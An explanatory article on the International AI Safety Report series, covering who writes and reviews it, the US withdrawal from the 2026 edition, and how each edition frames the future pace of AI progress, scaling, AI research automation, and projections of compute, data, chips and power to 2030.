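# What the International AI Safety Report says about the pace of AI progress and the automation of AI research

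## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who decides what it says?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of advanced AI. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared account of the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it, as the UK government explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), its web page on the first full edition. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He has chaired every publication in the series.

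The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It summarises existing research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might reduce those risks. The first publication noted that when experts disagree about the risks, it is often because they expect capabilities to advance at different speeds.

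### Five publications

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), known as the Interim Report, came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), known as the 2025 Report, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Its writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI shared test results from a new model, o3, which beat all earlier models on several of the hardest tests in the field. Bengio added a signed note at the front, writing that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these tests was out of reach.

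So the 2025 Report was partly out of date on the day it appeared, and the team began issuing short Key Updates between full editions. The first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025 and covers capabilities and their implications for several risks. Bengio wrote in its foreword that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year. The second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (2025), covers safeguards and risk management and contains much less about pace. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) gives its date as 25 November.

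The second full edition, the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India the same month (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

| Publication | Date | Occasion | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 75 |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | 96 |
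| First Key Update | October 2025 | New results on capabilities | 18 writers and 23 senior advisers, plus the government panel |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | New results on safeguards | 13 writers and 23 senior advisers, plus the government panel |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | More than 100 |

The figures for the Key Updates are counts of the names on their contributor pages, excluding the Chair. The UK government's web page rounds the 2025 Report's 96 experts up to 100.

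### Who writes it and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) briefly sets out the principles and procedures for producing the report. Under these rules, the Chair, Bengio, appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. He also has final authority over the report's scope, the make-up of the writing group and the content, including the wording.

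Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the 2026 Report's 33 writers, who work at universities, think tanks and research institutes. The 24 senior advisers are mostly well-known professors. A secretariat does the administration, with staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

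Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the United Nations, the European Union and, since the 2025 Report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees' backgrounds vary. For the 2025 Report, Canada nominated its chief science adviser, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

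The 2026 Report went through two rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts in their field. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry then received a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", so a company or a ministry can object to a sentence but cannot remove it.

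This differs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), one of the models the UK government had in mind when it announced the principles. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. For the AI report, their nominees provide "technical feedback only", and every full edition states that the independent experts writing it had full discretion over its content. Since the Chair decides the wording, the most natural reading is that this discretion protects the writers as a group from governments and companies, but doesn't give each writer a vote.

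The report also makes no policy recommendations, including on whether governments should slow AI down. The rules require neutrality on policy questions, and the full editions repeat this commitment. The Interim Report's account of future progress covers only the technology. It leaves out how regulation might affect the speed of development, although it acknowledges that the pace depends on regulation.

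### Why the text leaves disagreements open

Bengio, who chairs the report and chooses its writers, has publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. People who doubt this might suspect that the report would simply repeat his view. The main protection against that is a rule that reports must state clearly where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and present the debate objectively.

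Bengio and the secretariat first look for consensus among the panel's members. If they can't find it, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and a member who still objects may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The Interim Report has a page for such objections, headed "Differing views", but the contents lists of the two full editions have no such section. These rules applied only to the first report and called for a review before any later one. Still, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a summary page last updated in July 2025, describes the same option to record dissent.

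The contributor lists themselves are better evidence of balance than the rules are. They contain people who have argued against one another in public for years:

- Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser since 2024, and Sayash Kapoor, a writer since the 2025 Report, are Princeton computer scientists. They hold that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to work through the economy.
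- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a senior adviser since the 2025 Report, expects only modest productivity gains from AI over the next ten years.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and became a senior adviser in the same edition, has warned that AI may endanger human survival. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, an adviser from the start, has long argued that machines with badly specified goals could escape human control.
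- Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar joined the writing group for the 2026 Report. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and have written together about how AI that improves AI could set off extremely fast progress.

The lists don't show who drafted which passage, so there is no direct way to tell whether the arrival of Davidson and Hadshar shifted the 2026 Report towards scenarios of faster progress. But two years before they joined, the Interim Report already included the possibility of extremely rapid progress, alongside other experts' view that a slowdown was by far the most likely course.

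The 2025 Report says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Each edition also has a disclaimer that the text does not represent (in the 2026 wording, does not necessarily represent) the views of the Chair or any individual contributor. Readers who see "some experts think" can infer that a view has serious defenders, but not whether there are three or sixty of them. And a range wide enough for both Narayanan and Davidson to accept may be a fair summary, but it is a weak forecast because it is unlikely to turn out wrong.

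### The missing American nominee

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the panel for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. The panel list of 4 July 2025, on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, still includes an American, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. The two Key Updates that autumn still give the number of countries as 30.

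The United States is absent from the 2026 Report, but the other 29 countries remain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the figure of 29 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary on Bengio's website. The 2026 Report itself uses the easily misread phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because it counts the EU, the OECD and the UN as well as the 29 countries.

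Bengio confirmed at publication that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason is unknown. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or the refusal may be part of a wider withdrawal from international agreements, since the country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

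The US withdrawal probably had little effect on the report's content. Panel members only ever gave technical feedback, and the United States gave some before it withdrew. American researchers and companies took part as before, and the writers include people from Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. The political loss is larger, because the series exists to give governments a common set of facts, and the government of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, no longer backs it.

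### The narrower scope of 2026

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 Report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and loss of human control over AI, but it drops the 2025 Report's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

Bengio writes in his foreword that the change resulted from long consultation. He argues that careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high. He also wanted to complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a much broader remit. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed that panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio also co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases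 preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven domains, from economic effects to child safety. One of the seven is the trajectory of AI, so the two reports partly overlap.

The 2026 Report's narrower scope had little effect on its coverage of the pace of AI progress. Going by the contents pages, the part on future capabilities takes up about 5 pages in the Interim Report, 15 in the 2025 Report and 12 in the 2026 Report. The 2026 Report also draws on new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies and collects expert predictions. Comparing the editions on risk requires more care. Copyright and bias are missing from the 2026 Report because the writers narrowed its scope, so their absence is not evidence that those problems have shrunk.

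### The basic terms

Every edition explains progress in general-purpose AI through a few quantities. *Training compute* is the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled.

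*Inference scaling* means letting a model use more computation on each problem after it has been trained, for example by reasoning in steps before it answers. In his note on o3 in the 2025 Report, Bengio treats o3's results as a sign that this technique may overcome earlier limits, and adds that it generally makes a model more expensive to use. The 2026 Report calls it "inference-time scaling".

*AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It ranges from an assistant that writes part of the code for an experiment to a system that chooses and runs the experiments. It can also change the other quantities. For example, an AI system that discovers how to train models with less compute raises algorithmic efficiency, and developers can use that method to build its successor.

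## What range of future progress has each edition called possible?

Each of the three main editions gives a range of possible speeds for AI progress, and every range is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. The wording has changed twice, and the 2026 edition also changed the explanation of what the outcome depends on.

### The headline statements

Bengio's Interim Report of May 2024 says that experts "variously support the possibility" that capabilities will advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". Its summary adds that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". These views can overlap, because someone who puts 80% on a slowdown can also believe that extremely rapid progress is possible.

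The 2025 Report shortens this in its key findings, saying that advances in the coming months and years "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". The key findings no longer mention the view that a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome. The chapter on future capabilities keeps the three speeds but makes a stronger claim, that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories", whereas the Interim Report based its headline on expert opinion alone.

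Bengio and colleagues rewrote the statement for the 2026 Report, which says that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". They give shortages of data or energy as a possible cause of a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. They also report "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely.

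| Publication | Period | Statement on future pace | What the outcome mainly depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Coming years | "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" | Whether scaling and refining present methods is enough |
| 2025 Report, January 2025 | Coming months and years | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | The same question, plus the success of a new kind of scaling |
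| First Key Update, October 2025 | Mostly the months since January 2025 | No overall range | Not discussed as such |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Recent work on safeguards | Much less on pace | Not its subject |
| 2026 Report, February 2026 | To 2030 | "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically" | Bottlenecks against feedback loops |

Neither of the first two editions attaches a number to "slowly", "rapidly" or "extremely rapidly". The 2026 edition instead describes changes in speed. With a way to measure progress, readers can check whether it has sped up without agreeing on what counts as fast.

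That makes the 2026 statement easier to check than the earlier ones. It also makes it easy to mistake the middle option, "continue at current rates", for moderate progress, although those rates were already rapid. If they hold, Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems in 2030 to complete well-defined software tasks that take a human engineer several days.

The word "accelerate" causes a similar confusion. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published on the day of the 2026 Report's release, the AI news outlet Transformer introduced the Report as describing "accelerating capabilities". Bengio and colleagues treat dramatic acceleration as only one of three possible futures. They report that the length of software task AI agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months. This growth is exponential, so a doubling from 30 minutes to one hour adds 30 minutes and the next adds 60.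 Most people would call that acceleration, but in the 2026 Report's terms it is most naturally progress at the current rate, which would speed up only if the doublings came closer together.

At the other end, "plateau" is new to the headline. Taken literally, it is slower than "slowly", so the range now includes slower progress than before, even after a year of large gains. The two are compatible because the 2026 statement covers about four years, which is enough time for investors to lose patience or for a method to stop producing gains. A plateau would also start from a higher level than in 2024. Even in the slowest of the OECD's four scenarios for the 2026 Report, AI systems in 2030 quickly do some tasks that take people hours.

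### Scaling or breakthroughs?

In the first two editions, most of the range comes from disagreement among experts about whether AI companies' current approaches will be enough. The companies have made much of their progress by *scaling*, which means training models with ever more computing power and data, and by refining existing methods. The Interim Report attributes the disagreement to different views of past progress. Some researchers think each generation of models has become meaningfully better at understanding and reasoning, and they expect this to continue. Others think the gains have not addressed the basic problems.

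The case for scaling starts with *scaling laws*. Researchers train many models of different sizes and measure how badly each predicts the next word of a text. The error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. According to the 2025 Report, such curves have held while compute grew by factors of a million to a billion.

Abilities that people care about have improved too. According to the Interim Report, GPT-2, the best language model of 2019, could not always count to ten. In 2021, AI systems scored around 5% on MATH, a test with problems ranging from primary-school level to ones that challenge winners of international competitions. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%. Some researchers conclude from this record that much more compute, with "perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", could produce AI that performs most cognitive tasks at a broadly human level or better.

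This argument has gaps. Scaling laws are patterns in data, and no theory guarantees that they continue beyond the range researchers have tested. They also predict average error better than particular skills, some of which appear suddenly as models grow. Occasionally a larger model does worse. When researchers asked models to complete a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar ending, the larger ones were more likely to repeat the memorised version, although some such trends reverse at still larger sizes. News reports in late 2024 said that scaling had stopped working, but the 2025 Report says that nobody had scientifically established a breakdown of the main laws.

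Sceptics argue that deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, lacks parts of intelligence that scaling alone won't add. The Interim Report lists four of them:

- causal reasoning, or working out what brings about what
- abstraction from limited data, such as finding a rule from two or three examples
- common sense
- flexible world models, meaning internal pictures of how things work that a system can use to predict what happens next

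If the sceptics are right, human-level AI needs new ideas, and no one can predict when those will come. Developers would then have to make a new idea work with hardware, software and habits that developed around the old ones. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a major breakthrough, if AI needs one, "could take many years".

By the time of the 2025 Report, sceptics had more experiments to cite. In two studies, researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into simple school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell sharply, by 17.5% for a preview version of o1. Other researchers tested models on problems with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time should finish a ten-step problem correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), but real models deteriorate faster than a constant error rate would predict. Models also can't always use facts from their training data. A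 model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany can't always answer the question "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?"

These results are good evidence that the models don't reason the way a careful person does, but weaker evidence that scaling will fail. GPT-2 had equally real trouble with counting, and later models overcame it.

The optimists' evidence also has a weakness, because a model can score highly on a test by memorising the answers. Some developers have trained models on data that contained the test answers. But AI systems have also done well on problems whose solutions were not in their training data, including medal-level results at the international Olympiads in mathematics and computer science. Bengio and his co-authors add that evidence of memorisation doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning, since it can do both.

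The two sides are closer than they sound. The optimists allow for "moderate" innovations and the sceptics say "significant" ones are needed, but neither edition explains where one ends and the other begins. OpenAI's o1 model could be used to support either view. OpenAI trained it to write out long chains of intermediate steps, and it learned from its own attempts which chains led to correct answers. An optimist can call this another form of scaling, since performance rises with the computation the model uses, while a sceptic can call it a new idea that scaling alone would never have produced. The 2025 Report calls it a potentially more effective scaling method that might overcome earlier limits, which is roughly how the optimists would describe it. No result can settle the argument unless the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a breakthrough.

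The dispute also explains only part of the range. It shows why progress might be slow or rapid, but does little to explain how it could become *extremely* rapid, and the first two editions don't really explain this either. One possible route is a sudden breakthrough. The 2025 Report treats large, broad jumps in algorithms as rare, though it does not rule them out. It also notes that some new methods show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so researchers can miss them in small experiments. The other route is AI that speeds up its own development. Both editions mention this, but neither uses it to explain the range.

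### The o3 results and the Chair's note

OpenAI's o3 results, announced after the writers had stopped work in December 2024, were an early test of the 2025 wording, before the report was published. Bengio then added a note with a chart covering four tests: FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), AIME (a mathematics competition for elite students), SWE-bench (real software engineering problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning). He writes that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of these tests.

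He concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", but he left the official range unchanged. The sentence in the key findings still runs from slow to extremely rapid, with a dagger added to refer readers to the note. The finding itself doesn't rank the three speeds, so only readers who follow the dagger learn that the newest evidence favoured the upper part of the range. The note does not rule out a slowdown, but it gives no new evidence for one.

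Caution was reasonable in January 2025 because OpenAI had shared the results itself, and the public knew nothing about how o3 performed in real use, particularly on open-ended tasks. Some of the improvement on the chart also came from better supporting software and from letting the models compute for longer on each problem, which costs money. Bengio points to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released the same month, as evidence that researchers were already reducing those costs.

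The abstract reasoning result bears most directly on the older dispute, because sceptics had listed abstraction from limited data among the things that deep learning lacks. The result counts against the expectation that this gap would last, but it doesn't refute the broader view that AI needs new ideas, since o3 relied on the same recent change of method as o1. It did show that such a change can arrive and produce gains within months. The Interim Report estimated "many years" for a major breakthrough and gave readers little warning that smaller changes could do so much so soon.

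Bengio also writes in the note that the o3 results make it more important to understand how AI developers' own growing use of AI could affect the speed of further development, an early sign of how the 2026 edition would treat future progress.

### What the Key Updates say about pace

Adding a signed note to the front of a finished document was an emergency measure until the Key Updates made it routine. In his foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio writes that significant changes in AI can occur within months and "sometimes weeks".

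The decision to issue interim updates suggests that the team did not expect slow progress, which would have made them unnecessary. But publishing more often helps only with describing the present. The First Key Update gives no new range for future progress and does not say which part of the old range had become more likely.

It does record what had happened since January 2025, and most of the test results are large improvements:

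- In July 2025, several general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems.
- On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software problems, the best models went from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. At the start of 2024 they had solved almost none.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from more than 100 fields, the best score was about 26% by August 2025. Models from early 2024 scored below 5%.
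- The length of software and reasoning task that leading systems complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year.

The International AI Safety Report attributes these gains mainly to new training techniques and to extra computation when models are used, and much less to larger models. Developers were still scaling up, however, and the four largest training runs on record at that point were all for models from 2025.

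AI agents did less well on tests that resemble ordinary jobs. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service. On open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. These figures are a useful correction to the impression left by the Olympiad medals, but they don't show that progress was slow. Judging its speed would require scores on the same tasks from a year earlier.

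The First Key Update continues the debate about whether AI models can reason. It cites one study that found reasoning models fail completely above a certain level of complexity, even with enough computation available. Another found that scores could drop by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Some researchers take this as a sign that the models do sophisticated pattern matching and do not truly reason. The Update leaves open whether these flaws will limit practical usefulness and whether better techniques will remove them. These questions are more practical than the one in the first two editions, which was whether deep learning has the right ingredients for intelligence.

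On this evidence, the slow end of the January 2025 range looks wrong for mathematics and programming, since a jump from inconsistent results to an Olympiad gold medal is hard to call slow. It is impossible to say whether progress in 2025 was "rapid" or "extremely rapid", because the January 2025 report did not define the difference. For office work and other loosely defined tasks, the evidence in the First Key Update is too thin to choose between the three speeds.

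The Second Key Update, on safeguards, added little to this picture.

### From breakthroughs to bottlenecks

The dispute over whether deep learning will stall is no longer central in the February 2026 Report. The view that it will stall gets only part of a sentence: some experts "expect that current training techniques will plateau". The chapter on capabilities by 2030 focuses instead on what could hold progress back or speed it up.

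AI progress depends on compute, better algorithms and data. All three have grown exponentially, and Bengio and colleagues judge that they could technically keep growing at such rates until about 2030. Progress could still slow if developers run short of data, energy, chips or money. If AI products don't earn enough revenue, companies may cut their spending, and further gains would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. Progress could instead speed up through the feedback loop in which better AI accelerates the research that produces better AI.

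The feedback loop from automating AI research gives "accelerate dramatically" a named mechanism, which "extremely rapid" never had. The executive summary presents this loop as the leading example of how progress might accelerate dramatically, but the chapter is more cautious and treats it as one more uncertainty. The chapter's passage on AI research automation appears under the heading "What bottlenecks might slow down progress?", next to weak financial returns and slow adoption by businesses, and the passage's title says that the size of the effect is unclear.

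The new framing is easier for governments to use. Officials can find out how much electricity a data centre has secured or how much revenue an AI company reports, but they can't easily find out whether a neural network has a flexible world model. Disagreements about bottlenecks also get resolved over time, as it becomes clear whether the chips have arrived.

However, this framing can make physical limits look like the main obstacle. If the sceptics of 2024 were right, a company's models would stop improving in the ways that matter even if it had all the chips, power and capital it wanted. The 2026 Report still includes this possibility in the OECD's two slower scenarios, where present methods reach fundamental limits or cope poorly with things like continual learning (picking up new skills after training).

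The main text also contains a narrower and probably better version of the old dispute. The new reasoning techniques have produced gains mostly in mathematics and programming, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether these gains will carry over to other fields, such as legal or scientific reasoning.

The 2025 Report had already described a likely cause of the difficulty. Developers can train models on the models' own output when a computer can check the answers, such as proofs or programs. In medical research, checking an answer may take an experiment that lasts months or years, so a model can't practise millions of times with instant feedback as it can in mathematics. Unlike the argument about common sense, this one leads to a clear prediction. If the doubters are right, scores in mathematics and programming should keep climbing while progress in fields without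 quick checks lags well behind.

The 2026 range is symmetrical, but the surrounding text favors continued improvement. The introduction says that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", and the sentence just before the three options describes continued fast improvement as hard to predict, not as unlikely. The accompanying press release, from PR Newswire, goes further and says that capabilities "have continued to improve rapidly". This is compatible with the lack of consensus about the three paths, since even a marked slowdown would still be improvement. However, a complete plateau has less support in the text than its place in the headline suggests.

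The range also stops at 2030, and the factors that slow or sustain progress could change after that. Some experts expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain in the amounts that larger training runs need. Researchers might also learn to use these resources more efficiently, or find approaches that avoid the current bottlenecks. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly uncertain" which of these will matter most.

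## How much growth in computing power does the report project, and what could stop it?

Since about 2010, the compute used to train leading AI models has grown four- or fivefold a year. All three main editions project this trend forward, along with a trend towards training methods that need less compute. The Interim Report extends both to the end of 2026, and the 2025 and 2026 Reports extend them to 2030.

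| Edition | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Combined | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim Report | 4x a year | 1.5x to 3x a year | 6x to 12x a year | 40x to 100x the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, with methods 3x to 20x more efficient |
| 2025 Report | 4x a year | 3x a year | 12x a year | Roughly 100x by the end of 2026 and 10,000x by 2030, relative to 2023 |
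| 2026 Report | 5x a year | 2x to 6x a year | 10x to 30x a year | 125x by 2030 in one place, roughly 3,000x in another |

The combined column multiplies the two columns before it to give growth in *effective compute*, the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the older methods. The Interim Report's figures give total growth of between 120x (40 × 3) and 2,000x (100 × 20) for the whole period to the end of 2026. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about efficiency.

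The 2025 Report's two compute figures are consistent. At 4x a year, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, so a second one would be complete by spring 2030. Bengio also expected efficiency to improve about 27x by the end of 2026, which brings the growth in effective compute to 2,700x, above the top of the Interim Report's range. Both editions say that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012, so new evidence doesn't explain the higher projection. That halving rate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which was near the top of the Interim Report's range and became the central estimate in the next edition.

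### Two figures for 2030

The 2026 Report contains two incompatible projections. In the key information box that opens the chapter, Bengio and colleagues write that training compute could grow "125-fold by 2030" without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. In the main text, they write that if the trend continues until 2030, developers could train models with "roughly 3,000 times" more compute than today. Growth of 5x a year gives 125x after three years (5³) and 3,125x after five (5⁵).

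The report doesn't explain why its two figures, 125x and 3,000x, differ. It supports the larger one with trend data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, but gives no reference for the smaller one. Different starting years are a likelier explanation than physical limits, because the same chapter describes growth at current rates as feasible until around 2030, which would allow the full 3,000x. From February 2026 to the end of 2030 is almost five years. The three years behind the 125x figure would be right only for a period that starts in 2027 and stops when 2030 begins.

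The larger figure also fits the earlier projection better. The largest 2023 model with a publicly reported compute budget, Inflection-2, took about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the earlier projection of 10,000-fold growth leads to about 10²⁹. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Growing 3,000-fold from there would bring them to 3 × 10²⁹, close to the earlier projection, while growing 125-fold would bring them to only about 10²⁸, a sharp slowdown.

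The efficiency projection is also inconsistent with the growth rate it assumes. Bengio and colleagues write that if algorithms keep improving "at the upper bound of current estimates", developers could match existing capabilities with 10x to 100x less compute by 2030. At the upper bound of 6x a year, the saving would pass 100x in about two and a half years and reach almost 1,300x in four. A saving of 10x to 100x over four years needs only 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which is in the low to middle part of the range of estimates. The rate matters to regulators who use training compute to decide which models to watch, because a rapid fall in the compute needed for a given ability would make any fixed threshold outdated much sooner.

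The range of 2x to 6x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which found that efficiency had improved about 3x a year but could not rule out other rates in that range. In its box of key information, the report uses this range of past rates as a projection. Over five years, with compute growing 5x a year, effective compute would rise 100,000-fold at the bottom of the efficiency range and 24 million-fold at the top.

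### Is compute growing as projected?

The Interim Report's projection runs to the end of 2026. If the largest 2023 model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which took 10²⁵ FLOP, the projection implies that the largest models will take at least 4 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The 2026 Report says that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too imprecise to show whether growth is on schedule.

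Companies often keep their compute figures secret. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4, the model that the 2025 Report uses as its starting point. In the same edition, Bengio warns that estimates for recent undisclosed models may be wrong by a factor of five, equal to a full year of growth at 5x a year.

A leading company's newest flagship model doesn't necessarily use more training compute than the one before it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This doesn't show that the largest training runs have stopped growing. But GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, which raises the question of how well training compute predicts ability.

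### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error, known as *training loss*, falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute brings a further improvement of predictable size, so even a 3,000x increase amounts to only about three and a half tenfold steps, and a 125x increase to about two.

Loss is an average over a huge amount of text. A model can lower it by getting slightly better at grammar, facts, arithmetic or any other skill that helps to predict words, and the scaling law doesn't predict which skills will improve. For example, language models above a certain size became able to add large numbers accurately when users prompted them to work step by step, but the loss curve doesn't show in advance what that size is.

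Researchers disagree about how sudden such changes are. The Interim Report cites work showing that some of them look gradual on a more continuous measure of progress. For example, if a test gives credit only for completely correct sums, a model that gets more and more digits right will score zero for a long time and then appear to jump. Finer measures may therefore give earlier warning, but it is unclear how much earlier, or for which abilities.

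Even the improvement that scaling laws predict may not be worth much to customers. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, although Bengio and colleagues say its technical gains were consistent with those laws.

Developers can also raise performance without a larger training run. Bengio reports that many techniques applied after the initial training improved scores on a given test more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Inference scaling can also raise performance. The projections therefore probably understate how much capabilities could improve. They also can't show which abilities will improve, so researchers have to measure performance on tasks directly, for example with time horizons.

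### Enough data, but of what kind?

Across the three editions, concern about physical limits eased and doubts about money grew. The 2025 Report still said it was "more likely" than not that the pace of scaling would become infeasible after the 2020s. The 2026 Report attributes that view only to "some experts".

Much of the evidence on limits comes from Epoch AI, and at least one of its researchers was in the writing group for each main edition. This is reasonable because few other organisations do this work, but an error in Epoch's estimates could remain in several editions without an independent group noticing.

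Developers have expanded their training datasets by about 2.5x a year. In the Interim Report, Bengio warned that a shortage of good online text might soon limit this growth, and he listed ways around the shortage. Training on the same text four times helps roughly as much as training once on four times as much text, although further repeats help less. Adding computer code to the training data improved performance on ordinary language about as much as doubling the language data.

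The January 2025 report concluded that there is probably enough data until 2030. That conclusion counts images, video and other material as well as text, because growth at recent rates could use up human-written internet text by then. According to the report, the best available estimates suggest that all this data together would support training runs between 1,000 and 10 million times larger than GPT-4's. If training compute grows 4x a year, developers would reach the low end of that range in about 2028, two years before 2030.

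Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or part of a word), and that the largest training datasets are already nearly that large. Four more years of growth at 2.5x a year would require almost forty times as much. Video could supply 100 to 1,000 times the public internet's stock of text, but they point out that a single frame contains less meaning than a paragraph.

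Training on models' own output helps mainly where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, errors can build up as each generation of models learns from the last. So an overall shortage of data is unlikely to stop scaling before 2030, but a shortage of useful data could slow progress in many fields.

### Chips and the links between them

In May 2024, Bengio thought suppliers might not keep up with demand for AI chips. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, and production depends on a complex supply chain. Eight months later, the 2025 Report concluded that companies could probably overcome these problems.

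The main source for this change is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 100,000 times larger than GPT-4's, ten times more than the 10,000x increase implied by the existing trend. They also estimated that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time, so a leading developer can keep growing for a while by buying a larger share.

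The 2026 Report repeats this argument and both numbers, but the 10,000x figure assumes the old growth rate of 4x a year. At the 5x a year that Bengio and colleagues now use, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training compute would pass 100,000x, the estimated limit on chip supply, in spring 2030. That estimate is very uncertain, so this doesn't show that chips will run out, but the case for expecting enough of them is weaker than it was in 2025.

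A large training run also has to move enormous amounts of information between chips. Bengio cites estimates that this, together with the time needed to process data, will make training runs impossible somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's size. The 2025 Report's trend reaches the lower figure in 2030. He adds that new techniques or simple workarounds may remove the limit. The 2026 Report's chapter on capabilities by 2030 doesn't discuss the limit, and gives no result that would justify dropping it.

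### How much power would a 2030 training run need?

The power estimate changed more than any other. The 2025 Report gives 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) for the largest training run of 2030, and the 2026 Report gives 4 to 16 GW, enough for millions of American homes. The faster growth rate could account for much of the increase, since growing 5x a year instead of 4x for five years produces about three times as much compute.

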